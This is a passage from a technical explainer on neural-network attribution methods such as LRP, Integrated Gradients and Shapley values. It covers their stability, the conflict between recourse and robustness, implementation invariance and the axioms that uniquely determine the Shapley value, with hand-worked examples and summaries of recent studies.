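Binder and colleagues also measured how quickly averaged heatmaps stabilise. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they made two separate sets of altered copies, averaged the heatmaps within each set, and computed the distance between the two averages. They altered the photographs either by adding Gaussian noise or by changing brightness, contrast and colour. In the 2025 preprint, the distances for the gradient were typically hundreds or thousands of times larger than for LRP, mostly because the scores have different units. After they rescaled every average to the same length, the gradient's distances were only about two to five times those of the z+ rule.

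The revised version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, which Binder and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, is less favourable to LRP-γ. For each LRP rule, the table gives the gradient's median distance divided by the rule's, after rescaling, with 50 copies in each set. Values above 1 favour LRP.

| Network | Alteration | z+ rule | LRP-β, β = 1 | LRP-γ, γ = 1,000 | Lifted LRP-γ, γ = 1,000 |
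|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | noise | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | colour | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | noise | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | colour | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | noise | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | colour | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

The z+ rule did better than the gradient throughout. Plain LRP-γ usually did several times worse, even though γ = 1,000 should make it almost the same as the z+ rule. A modified version called lifted LRP-γ mostly fixed this. Even before rescaling, the ratio for plain LRP-γ on EfficientNet with Gaussian noise fell from 2,668 in the preprint to 0.6 in the revised paper. The theory doesn't rule out poor results for plain LRP-γ, because it relies on a condition on γ that, according to the preprint, the team never checked in these networks. Trained networks have biases, and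 EfficientNet and Swin use activation functions other than ReLU, so the argument that active ReLU neurons avoid the problem may not apply.

In the settings tested, making heatmaps smoother did not make them less faithful. In tests that removed the highest-scoring parts of an image, heatmaps were less faithful when γ was too low or β too high. On Swin, even a γ of 10 was too low.

### Typical changes instead of the worst case

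A network may have boundaries that realistic inputs almost never approach. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, therefore measure the average effect of small, realistic changes instead of the largest possible one. Their explanation drift $\Delta(x)$ is the expected difference between the explanation before and after a random change, and their Explanation Reliability Index is

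$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}.$$

An index of 1 means that the explanation didn't change. The same formula covers input noise, redundant features, retraining, data shifts and the passage of time, depending on which changes one samples.

On the max network, suppose a random change lowers $x_1$ by 0.01 and raises $x_2$ by 0.01 half the time, and does nothing otherwise. If drift is measured as the sum of absolute differences, Gradient × Input has an index of 0.33 at (2.01, 2) and the z+ rule has 0.99. The order reverses at (3, 2), far from the diagonal, where Gradient × Input has 0.995 and the z+ rule has 0.990, because the z+ rule gives credit to both inputs and both scores move. An average over ordinary inputs could therefore favour Gradient × Input, even though its explanation jumps at the diagonal. Whether that is a flaw depends on how often real inputs fall near a boundary,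 which may be often in deep networks with many boundaries.

Sengupta and colleagues base the index on four axioms: stability under small perturbations, consistent treatment of redundant features, smooth evolution, and robustness to shifts in the data distribution. The stability axiom is weak because it assumes the property in question, that the explanation changes at no more than some fixed rate near $x$, and concludes only that a small perturbation causes a small change. Gradient × Input has no such rate at the diagonal of the max network, so the axiom as written doesn't apply to it there. The axiom on distribution shifts makes a similar assumption for all inputs.

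Sengupta and colleagues tested explanation methods on brain recordings, activity data from wearable sensors, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs. Gradient-based methods and methods based on Shapley values were often unstable. Methods that measure statistical dependence between features and predictions, such as mutual information, were consistently more reliable. Some of them are stable because they give every input the same scores, and the researchers describe mutual information as a reference baseline that does not explain individual predictions. They intend the index to complement measures of faithfulness, and it can't replace them because a constant heatmap would score a perfect 1.

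### Should an explanation be smooth where the function has a kink?

In the max network, only $x_1$ affects the output on one side of the diagonal, and only $x_2$ does on the other. The correct answer to which input to increase therefore switches abruptly at the diagonal, and a method that blurred the switch would be misleading. This makes continuity a poor axiom for measures of sensitivity.

Continuity is a more reasonable requirement for measures of contribution, because these can be defined without derivatives. Shapley values with a zero baseline, for example, average the effect of switching on each input over all possible orders. At (2.01, 2), switching on $x_1$ raises the output by 2.01 if it comes first and by 0.01 if it comes second, an average of 1.01. For $x_2$ the effects are 2 and 0, an average of 1. The z+ rule gives the same scores as Shapley values here and at every other non-negative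 input of this network. Since Shapley values are averages of differences between outputs of the function, they are continuous whenever the function is. If the output changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, each Shapley value changes by at most $2K$. Contribution scores therefore need not jump at the kink. Gradient × Input does because it extrapolates from the local slope, which changes abruptly there even though the output does not.

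Computing exact Shapley values takes the network's output for every subset of the inputs, and an image has too many subsets for that. The exact match with the z+ rule is specific to this small network, so it doesn't show that LRP computes Shapley values in general.

### Recourse and robustness can conflict

Some people, such as rejected loan applicants, want to use an explanation to learn what they could change to get a different decision. Researchers call this recourse. In 2023, Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved that attributions cannot in general both provide recourse and be robust, where robust means that the scores depend continuously on the input.

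The recourse requirement is that whenever a limited change to the input would achieve a sufficiently good outcome, the scores must point in the direction of such a change. By the theorem, there are continuous functions for which no attribution method can both meet this requirement at every input and be continuous.

A function of one input shows why. Let $f(x) = |x|$, which a network with two ReLU neurons can compute. Suppose that an applicant can change $x$ by at most 1 and succeeds if the output is then at least 1. An applicant at 0.5 can reach 1 but not −1, so the score must be positive. An applicant at −0.5 can reach −1 but not 1, so the score must be negative. If the score is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point gets no direction to move in, even though every applicant between −0.5 and 0.5 can reach 1 or −1. This is true of any continuous score,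 however the method computes it.

Conservation makes recourse even harder in this example. Any conserving method must give the only input a score of $|x|$, which is continuous but positive on both sides of zero, so an applicant at −0.5 who follows the score would change $x$ in the wrong direction. The plain derivative is −1 below zero and 1 above it, which gives the right direction everywhere except at zero, where it jumps.

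The theorem applies only to some functions. For a linear model, for example, the weights provide recourse and are the same for every input. The theorem also assumes a single list of scores per input. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of attributions instead, which could tell the applicant in the middle that both directions work. Another option is to give up continuity only near the points where the best advice changes, and to warn people there that a small difference in their data would change the advice. A third is to use continuous scores to explain what contributed to a decision and to give separate advice on how to change it. That seems the most natural option for LRP and Shapley values, which divide up an output and were never meant to show how to change it.

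## Implementation invariance: do equivalent networks get the same explanation?

A network with different neurons can produce the same outputs as the max network. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however much the networks differ inside. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give functionally equivalent networks identical scores, so testing it takes two networks. They reason that attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, which doesn't involve hidden neurons.

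### Gradients and ratios

Gradients satisfy the axiom because they depend only on the function. If two networks always have equal outputs, a small change to an input changes both outputs equally. Backpropagation works through the hidden neurons, but the chain rule removes them from the result. If $g$ feeds into a hidden quantity $h$, which feeds into the output $f$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial g},$$

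and $h$ does not appear on the right. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients use only gradients and input values, so both methods inherit the property.

DeepLIFT and LRP use ratios in place of derivatives. At each nonlinearity, DeepLIFT divides the change in the neuron's output, between the baseline and the actual input, by the change in its net input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that such methods fail because the chain rule does not hold for these ratios. With Δ for the change from the baseline, they write

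$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g} \neq \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g}.$$

Taken literally, this is wrong, because $\Delta h$ cancels and the two sides are equal. The argument works only if the neuron has several inputs. The ratio then describes the combined change of these inputs, and each input's share depends on which terms the network adds together in the same neuron.

Their counterexample does have this form:

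$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1 < 1$, and then both networks output zero. At (3, 1) both output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives both (1.5, −0.5). DeepLIFT, worked out by hand, gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$. In $f$, the output neuron's net input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In $g$, the bias of −1 is in the neuron that takes $x_1$ as input, so that neuron contributes 2 instead of 3, and the output neuron leaves both contributions unchanged.

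Whether LRP fails here depends on how it treats the biases. If each bias keeps its own share of the relevance, LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input on ReLU networks, so it gives (3, −1) for both networks. If the biases are left out of the denominator, LRP gives the same two conflicting answers as DeepLIFT. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP is implementation-invariant only for the standard rules on specific families of architecture. Even that claim is slightly too broad, because the z+ rule is as standard as most LRP rules and is not implementation-invariant for networks that compute the maximum of two numbers.

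### Three ways to compute a maximum

For non-negative inputs, the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can also be written as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which adds to $x_2$ any amount by which $x_1$ exceeds it. Swapping the inputs gives a third version. The table shows the scores at (3, 2), again worked out by hand.

| Network | Gradient × Input, LRP-0 | LRP-γ with γ = 1 | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
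| $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3)$, the max network | 3, 0 | 2.25, 0.75 | 2, 1 |
| $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

In the second network, $x_2$ contributes 2 to the output directly and the hidden neuron contributes 1. That neuron receives +3 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$. The z+ rule ignores the −2, so $x_1$ gets the neuron's whole score of 1 and $x_2$ keeps its 2. In the third network, the hidden neuron is off and $x_1$ gets the full score of 3. The z+ rule therefore ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$ in one network and gives it 0 in the other, although the two networks produce the same output for every input. The other two axioms don't rule this out, because in all three networks the scores add up to 3 and the z+ scores vary continuously with the input.

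The z+ scores of the second and third networks correspond to the two orders in which the inputs can switch on. Suppose both inputs start at zero. If $x_2$ switches on first, the output rises to 2, then to 3 when $x_1$ follows, which gives the second network's scores of (1, 2). The opposite order gives the third network's scores of (3, 0). Averaging the two networks' formulas gives the original max network, and averaging their scores gives its scores of (2, 1), which are the Shapley values. The z+ rule's agreement with Shapley values on the max network, which looked like a point in its favour, therefore depends on one symmetric implementation.

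Montavon's 2019 comparison also contains two implementations of one function, and Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, say that their relevance scores "differ tremendously". We can make the difference as large as we like. If the max network gets a third input, $x_3 = 1$, and the output neuron adds $10x_3$ through one hidden neuron and subtracts $10x_3$ through another, the output is still 3 and the function still doesn't depend on $x_3$. But the z+ rule counts only the positive contributions, which now total 13, so $x_3$ receives 10/13 of the output, or about 2.3. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) adds two neurons that cancel each other to VGG-19, an image classifier, in a set-up where parts of the image have no influence on the score. Almost all the relevance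 then goes to those parts. Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but pairs of neurons that partly cancel are common.

### What the axiom can mean at a hidden layer

Equivalent networks may have no neurons in common. The max network has three hidden neurons, with scores of 0.5, 0 and 2.5, while the version that starts from $x_2$ has only two, with scores of 2 and 1. These scores can't be compared neuron by neuron, so a layer-wise test needs a narrower axiom.

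One possibility is to keep a layer fixed and replace only the part of the network above it. The activations at that layer then serve as inputs to the upper part, and the original axiom applies to them. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a 2024 forum post from an AI safety organisation, states a similar version of the axiom for two hidden layers. If a neuron in the later layer is the same function of the earlier layer in two networks, its activation must be divided among the earlier neurons in the same way. Gradient × Input passes because its hidden scores use only the activations at the layer and the gradient of the part above. The z+ rule fails because the three networks in the table could sit on top of a layer whose activations are 3 and 2. Replacing one block at a time would also show which steps of a backward pass depend on the implementation.

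We can also keep the neurons but change their units. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. The neuron's activation grows by a factor of $c$ and the derivative with respect to it shrinks by the same factor, so a hidden score based on the derivative alone changes, while Gradient × Input's product does not. LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z+ rule also give the same scores, because they use only the relative sizes of the contributions to a neuron. LRP-ε's scores change, because ε stays the same size while the sums around it grow. With ε = 1 in the last step, LRP-ε gave the max network scores of 2 and 0.33 at (3, 2). With $c = 100$ for all three hidden neurons, the scores become 2.98 and 0.01.

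Layers without a nonlinearity of their own can be rewritten in more ways without changing the network's output. Each block of a transformer reads from, and adds to, a running list of activations called the residual stream. We can rotate the coordinates of this list and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights. This doesn't work in a ReLU layer, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The coordinates before and after a rotation are different quantities, so their scores can't be equal, but they should be compatible. Apollo Research's version of this requirement is consistency under coordinate transformations. If a rotation puts the whole activation vector along one axis, that axis must get the full score and every other axis must get zero.

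Suppose a layer has the activations (3, 4) and the next step multiplies them, giving 12. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients scores them 6 and 6. A method that raises the first coordinate from zero before the second scores them 0 and 12. Now rotate the axes so that the first one points along (3, 4). Integrated Gradients gives this axis all 12, because the straight path from zero stays on it. The two-step path goes through (3, 0) in the original coordinates, which is off the new first axis. Integrating the gradient along that path gives the first new axis 13.68 and the second −1.68, even though the activation along the second is zero.

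The requirement has the awkward implication that, for a single input, only the direction of the activation vector mattered, as someone concedes in a reply under the post. Apollo Research looks for structure that a network reuses across many inputs, so it takes the root mean square of the scores over a dataset. These averages no longer add up to the activation they explain.

Moving the zero point of a hidden neuron can also change the explanation without changing the function. If we add 100 to a linear neuron's activation of 5 and correct for it in the next layer's bias, the network computes the same function, but any score that measures the neuron from zero becomes 21 times larger. Zero is therefore an arbitrary baseline at such a layer. The average activation over a dataset is a natural alternative, but a layer's average usually isn't what the layer computes from the average of the layer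 below, so the totals no longer match from layer to layer. Apollo Research leaves the choice open. Conductance avoids the problem by counting only how the neuron changes as the input moves away from the input's baseline. But the hidden activations usually follow a curve as this happens, so conductance can violate the requirement about rotated axes.

### Products in transformers

AttnLRP divides a product's relevance equally between two factors, so its scores for three factors depend on which two the network multiplies first. For example, if $a = b = c = 2$, the output $abc$ is 8. If the network computes $(ab)c$, the rule gives 4 to $c$ and 4 to $ab$, then splits the 4 for $ab$ equally between $a$ and $b$, so the scores for $(a, b, c)$ are (2, 2, 4). If it computes $a(bc)$, the scores are (4, 2, 2). The three inputs have the same value and play the same role in the function, but the one multiplied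 last gets twice as much relevance as each of the others.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof with the inputs 2, 3 and 4, for which the scores are (6, 6, 12) or (12, 6, 6) depending on the brackets. One example is enough, since the axiom must hold for every pair of equivalent networks. The paper compares AttnLRP with leave-one-out, which scores an input by how much the output drops without it. Removing any input lowers the product to zero, so leave-one-out gives each input the whole output wherever the brackets are. These scores total three times the output, so leave-one-out satisfies implementation invariance but not conservation. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each input a third of the output.

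Three-way products occur in transformers. An attention head computes queries, keys and values from the tokens, then averages the values. Some efficient models, called linear attention models, leave out the softmax. Without it, the head's output is the matrix product $QK^\top V$, which a programmer can compute as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. AttnLRP's rule gives half the relevance to the values in the first case and to the queries in the second, and a quarter to each of the other two arrays.

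You et al. tested implementation invariance on a one-layer linear attention network. The network classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. The researchers compared two copies that had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. They measured how well the two copies' pixel scores correlated with each other, and how well each copy's scores correlated with leave-one-out.

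| Method | Between the two copies | With leave-one-out, each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37, −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07, −0.07 |

AttnLRP's scores changed only partially when the order changed, perhaps because queries, keys and values all come from the same pixels. Integrated Gradients was perfectly invariant but still tended to rank pixels in the opposite order to leave-one-out. So satisfying this axiom doesn't guarantee that a method's scores will match the effect of removing a pixel.

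The experiment does not carry over directly to ordinary attention, where the softmax sits between the two multiplications and fixes their order. You et al. say only that standard attention may also violate the axiom. They studied the softmax as a separate source of error. One problem is the default attention, which AttnLRP counts as a hidden bias. Another is that when the matching scores are large but similar, the derivative at the current point is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. CP-LRP skips the softmax, so the difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP measures how much harm the softmax step does.

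They ran both methods on BERT, a 12-layer text transformer from 2018, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The table gives each method's correlation with leave-one-out, and the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, where larger is better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
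| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, which has short texts, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did. On the longer IMDB reviews the two methods hardly differed in this respect, and You et al. suggest this is because the words of a long review are too redundant.

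To locate the error, they then skipped the softmax in only some of AttnLRP's layers. On SST, skipping it in a single layer raised the correlation from 0.22 to at most 0.32, in layer 10, and doing so in layers 1 to 4 made almost no difference. Skipping it in the lower half of the network gave 0.29, while skipping it in the upper half, layers 7 to 12, gave 0.55, slightly better than skipping it everywhere. They conclude that the softmax rule causes most of its error in the middle and later layers.

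Their IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Skipping the softmax in the first nine layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30. Skipping it in the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20 but improved the removal gap, widening it from 6.36 to 6.67, most of the way to CP-LRP's result.

I would also be careful about treating leave-one-out as the right answer, because the removal column shows that both LRP methods were about twice as good at ordering the tokens on IMDB. If two words in a review express the same opinion, removing either one alone barely changes the output, so leave-one-out gives both a low score. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the IMDB removal test deleted chunks of 16 tokens, whereas leave-one-out removed single tokens. The proof about products doesn't depend on these results.

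### Rewriting the network first

If a method's explanation depends on the network's implementation, one remedy is to rewrite the network in a standard form before explaining it. Pahde and colleagues call this canonization. It replaces the network with one that computes the same function but lacks the components that cause problems, mainly batch normalization.

After training, batch normalization subtracts a fixed average $\mu$ from each activation, multiplies the result by $s$ and adds $\beta$. If it follows a linear layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$, then

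$$s\,(w^\top x + b - \mu) + \beta = (s w)^\top x + \bigl(s(b - \mu) + \beta\bigr),$$

so one linear layer with new weights and a new bias can do the work of both.

Suppose a linear neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$, batch normalization multiplies the result by −1, and a ReLU follows. At (2, 3) the output is 1. If the first two steps are fused into a single neuron that computes $x_2 - x_1$, the z+ rule assigns the whole score to $x_2$, the input that raised the output. In the unfused network, the score passes back through the multiplication to the linear neuron. The z+ rule then assigns all of it to $x_1$, because only $x_1$ contributes positively to $x_1 - x_2$. Gradient × Input gives (−2, 3) for both networks.

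*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) was an early proposal to fuse batch normalization layers for LRP, when some implementations skipped them. It reached no firm conclusion about fully connected networks, where LRP and batch normalization seemed incompatible. LRP's developers have since adopted fusion. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) accepts that rule-based attributions are not implementation invariant and gives this as the reason for canonization.

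Fusing is harder when the normalization comes before the linear layer, because padding at the edges of an image makes the new bias vary with position. It is even harder in DenseNets, image classifiers in which every block passes its output to all later blocks, because a ReLU separates the normalization from the next linear layer. Pahde and colleagues move the ReLU before the normalization by changing its threshold, after which fusion works as usual.

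They compared explanations before and after canonization on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. To measure faithfulness, they blurred image regions in order of relevance and recorded how far the class score fell. A larger drop means a more faithful explanation. The last column uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional ones.

| Network | z+ rule | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-ε with z+ |
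|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

Canonization made a large difference on DenseNet, where it also cut the explanations' sensitivity to small input changes by more than half. It made almost no difference on ResNet, and with one rule on EfficientNet it made the explanations clearly worse. Pahde and colleagues attribute the worse result to that rule being a poor choice for EfficientNet. In a separate search over LRP-γ settings on VGG-13, the γ for the lowest layers that gave the most faithful explanations depended on whether the network had been canonized, so a rule tuned on one implementation may not suit another.

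Canonization makes a method invariant only among networks that the procedure reduces to the same form. The three max networks contain no batch normalization, so canonization leaves them unchanged and the z+ rule still explains them differently. You et al. suggest, but have not implemented, canonizing whole attention blocks so that a method would explain the product of queries, keys and values in one step. For $abc$, each factor would get a third of the output.

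### Audits from 2026

Some researchers now apply equivalent rewrites to large models as a routine check on other internal measurements. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, examines gradients with respect to a network's weights, which engineers use to decide which attention heads to prune. Multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ leaves every attention score unchanged. The gradient for the query weights shrinks by $c$ and the one for the key weights grows by $c$. If their original sizes are $q$ and $k$, the head's combined score is

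$$S(c) = \sqrt{\frac{q^2}{c^2} + k^2 c^2}.$$

This has no upper limit as $c$ grows. Choosing a different $c$ for each head can therefore produce any ranking of the heads without changing any prediction, if no gradient is zero. Input gradients stay the same, as the chain-rule argument implies.

In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, such rescaling typically replaced two of the three heads with the largest gradients. In the most dramatic case, Kim pruned the 22 lowest-scoring heads from ELECTRA, a text transformer, and tested it on film reviews. Scores from the original and rescaled weights led to selections that differed in four heads. Accuracy was 50.92% with the selection based on the original weights and 94.84% with the one based on the rescaled weights, so scores from the weights that training happens to produce are not necessarily more reliable.

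How much this matters in practice depends on how large realistic rescalings are. Balancing the paired weights in eight public models took factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Mild rescaling changed fewer rankings in Kim's tests, though it still produced a gap of 18 percentage points in one test. Model compression software also deliberately rescales and rotates weights, often just before pruning.

Multiplying each gradient's size by the size of its weights removed the dependence, for the same reason that Gradient × Input is unaffected by a change of units. Balancing the paired weights first, which is a form of canonization, also removed it, as did measuring the effect of removing a head. Kim points out that balancing makes both versions of the model prune the same heads but doesn't ensure that those heads are dispensable.

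*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) instead rotates the hidden coordinates of five language models. It tests a measurement that counts how many directions carry real structure in a passage's activations. The measurement shuffles each coordinate's values among the tokens and counts the directions whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and always move together, so their joint direction has a variance of 2. Shuffling breaks the link between them and leaves a variance of about 1 in every direction, so the count is one. After a rotation that puts all the variance on a single coordinate, there is no link for shuffling to break. The shuffled data also has a variance of 2 along that coordinate, so the count is zero.

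In a test that isolated this effect, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. When the full measurement was used to decide whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer, the decision changed in a median of 26% of cases. Rerunning the shuffles with new random numbers changed none of the 1,200 decisions that Karasan checked. Measures that don't depend on the choice of axes stayed the same and separated the two kinds of passage about equally well.

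### Explaining the function or the computation

One objection to the axiom is that people often want to know how a network computes its output, and equivalent networks can compute it differently. A network that starts from $x_2$ and adds any excess of $x_1$ over $x_2$ follows a different procedure from one that starts from $x_1$. Pahde and colleagues describe LRP as explaining a prediction by passing messages through the network, a process that depends on the network's structure by design. On this view, a method that gave all three max networks the same explanation would omit how their computations differ.

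Differences in implementation can also matter in practice, for example to somebody who plans to prune or retrain a network. The three networks agree on non-negative inputs, but at (−1, −2) the max network outputs 0.5 while the version that starts from $x_2$ outputs −1. Even networks that agree everywhere can behave differently once a neuron is removed. At the input (3, 2), removing the hidden neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ lowers the output by 0.5 in one network and by 1 in the other.

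The usual reply is that input scores should describe the function a network computes. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that scores violating the axiom may reflect unimportant aspects of a model's structure instead of its decision surface. Sundararajan and colleagues add that when a network has more parameters than it needs, training can end at either of two sets of parameter values that compute the same function, depending on little more than the random starting point. A rejected loan applicant shouldn't get a different explanation because training started from a different random point.

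I find the reply convincing for input scores. Someone who reads (1, 2) as meaning that the second input mattered twice as much as the first is making a claim about the function, and an equivalent network with scores of (3, 0) contradicts that claim. The two scores also don't show which procedure the network followed, so the z+ rule gives up invariance without describing the computation. A defender of LRP could answer that the hidden scores do describe it, and that the input scores are only the last layer of a longer explanation.

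Hidden scores should be invariant to some function-preserving changes to the network, but not all. Karasan requires invariance when a measurement is supposed to describe the function or the evidence in the input, but not when it describes one chosen set of coordinates. An account of the network's internal algorithm should still stay the same under a change of units, because rescaling a neuron doesn't alter what the network does at any step. It should change when the algorithm does, and it needs tests that check whether the network actually uses the algorithm described.

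## Which sets of axioms single out a method

Conservation, continuity and implementation invariance together don't single out a method. The equal split that LRP's flat rule can produce, $R_i = f(x)/d$ for each of $d$ inputs, satisfies all three when $f$ is continuous, because every score is a fixed fraction of the output. But it gives every photograph a uniform grey heatmap. For the maximum network, it gives both inputs a score of 1.5 at (3, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 0).

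Layer-wise tests don't detect this. The equal split gives each of the three neurons in the max network's hidden layer a score of 1, and the scores again add up to 3. Any other fixed weights that sum to 1 also pass these tests, including a rule that gives the whole output to the top left pixel of every image. Ruling out such methods requires axioms about what the function does with each input.

### Null features, sensitivity, linearity and symmetry

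The null-feature axiom requires a score of zero for any input on which $f$ does not depend. Game theorists call such an input a dummy, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the axiom Sensitivity(b). The equal split violates the axiom for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, because it gives half the output to $x_2$. Experimenters can test whether a method satisfies the axiom on real networks by building in an input that the network provably ignores.

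Sensitivity, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(a), requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Completeness alone doesn't guarantee this, because it fixes only the sum of the scores. If the baseline output is zero, the rule that gives the whole output to the top left pixel is complete, but it gives every other pixel a score of zero. Completeness does imply sensitivity for methods that give zero to every feature that equals its baseline value, as Integrated Gradients does, because the differing feature then gets the entire difference in output. Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, two early ways of making heatmaps, break the axiom because they send nothing back through a ReLU that is off at the input.

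Linearity requires the scores for $\alpha f + \beta g$ to equal $\alpha$ times the scores for $f$ plus $\beta$ times the scores for $g$. Uniqueness proofs rely heavily on this axiom because it lets them break a complicated function into simple ones.

Symmetry requires two input variables to get equal scores if swapping them never changes $f$ and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

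If completeness replaces sensitivity, none of these axioms is redundant. Each method in the table breaks exactly one of them, assuming the baseline is zero and the network outputs zero there.

| Method | Scores for the maximum at (3, 2) | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split among all inputs | 1.5, 1.5 | null feature |
| Equal split among the inputs on which $f$ depends | 1.5, 1.5 | linearity |
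| Switch on $x_1$, then $x_2$, and record each change | 3, 0 | symmetry |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 0 | completeness |

An equal split among the relevant inputs is hardly better than an equal split among all inputs. For $f = 100x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), both splits give each input 50.5. Linearity rules this out. The scores are (100, 0) for $100x_1$ and (0, 1) for $x_2$, so the scores for $f$ must be their sum, (100, 1).

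### Deriving the Shapley value

Only one method satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the null-feature axiom among methods that use only the network's outputs at mixtures of the input and the baseline. Each mixture gives the features in some set $S$ their actual values and all other features their baseline values, and $v(S)$ is the network's output at that mixture. Sarpong and Commey call $v$ the single-reference value function. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ mixtures, which are the corners of the box between the baseline and the input.

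The axioms now apply to $v$. An input is null if adding it to a set never changes $v$. Two inputs are symmetric if, for every set that contains neither, adding one changes $v$ by the same amount as adding the other. Lloyd Shapley proved the uniqueness theorem in 1953 for games in which $v(S)$ is the amount that a coalition $S$ of players can earn.

The proof starts with very simple games. For a non-empty set $T$ of inputs, let $u_T(S)$ be 1 if $S$ contains all of $T$, and 0 otherwise. Inputs outside $T$ are null in this game, so they get 0. Inputs in $T$ are symmetric, so they get equal scores. The scores sum to 1 by completeness, so each input in $T$ gets $1/|T|$, where $|T|$ is the number of inputs in $T$.

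Every $v$ that is zero for the empty set is a combination of these simple games in exactly one way:

$$v = \sum_{T} c_T\, u_T, \qquad c_T = v(T) - \sum_{U \subsetneq T} c_U,$$

where $T$ and $U$ are non-empty. (If the baseline output isn't zero, one subtracts it first.) Linearity then fixes every score:

$$R_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

For the maximum at (3, 2), $x_1$ alone gives 3, $x_2$ alone gives 2, and both together give 3. So $c_{\{1\}} = 3$, $c_{\{2\}} = 2$ and $c_{\{1,2\}} = 3 - 3 - 2 = -2$. The −2 corrects for double counting, since either input can raise the output to 2 without the other. Dividing the −2 equally between the inputs gives $3 - 1 = 2$ for $x_1$ and $2 - 1 = 1$ for $x_2$.

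Averaging over all the orders in which the inputs can switch on gives the same result. In a random order, $u_T$ jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of $T$ switches on, and each member is equally likely to be last. Written out,

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

### The three properties are compatible

If the output at the baseline is zero, Shapley values satisfy conservation, continuity and implementation invariance. They sum to $f(x) - f(\bar{x}) = f(x)$, they are continuous whenever $f$ is, and they depend only on the network's outputs, not on how its hidden neurons compute them. Gradient × Input violates continuity and the z+ rule violates implementation invariance, but no theorem rules out satisfying both.

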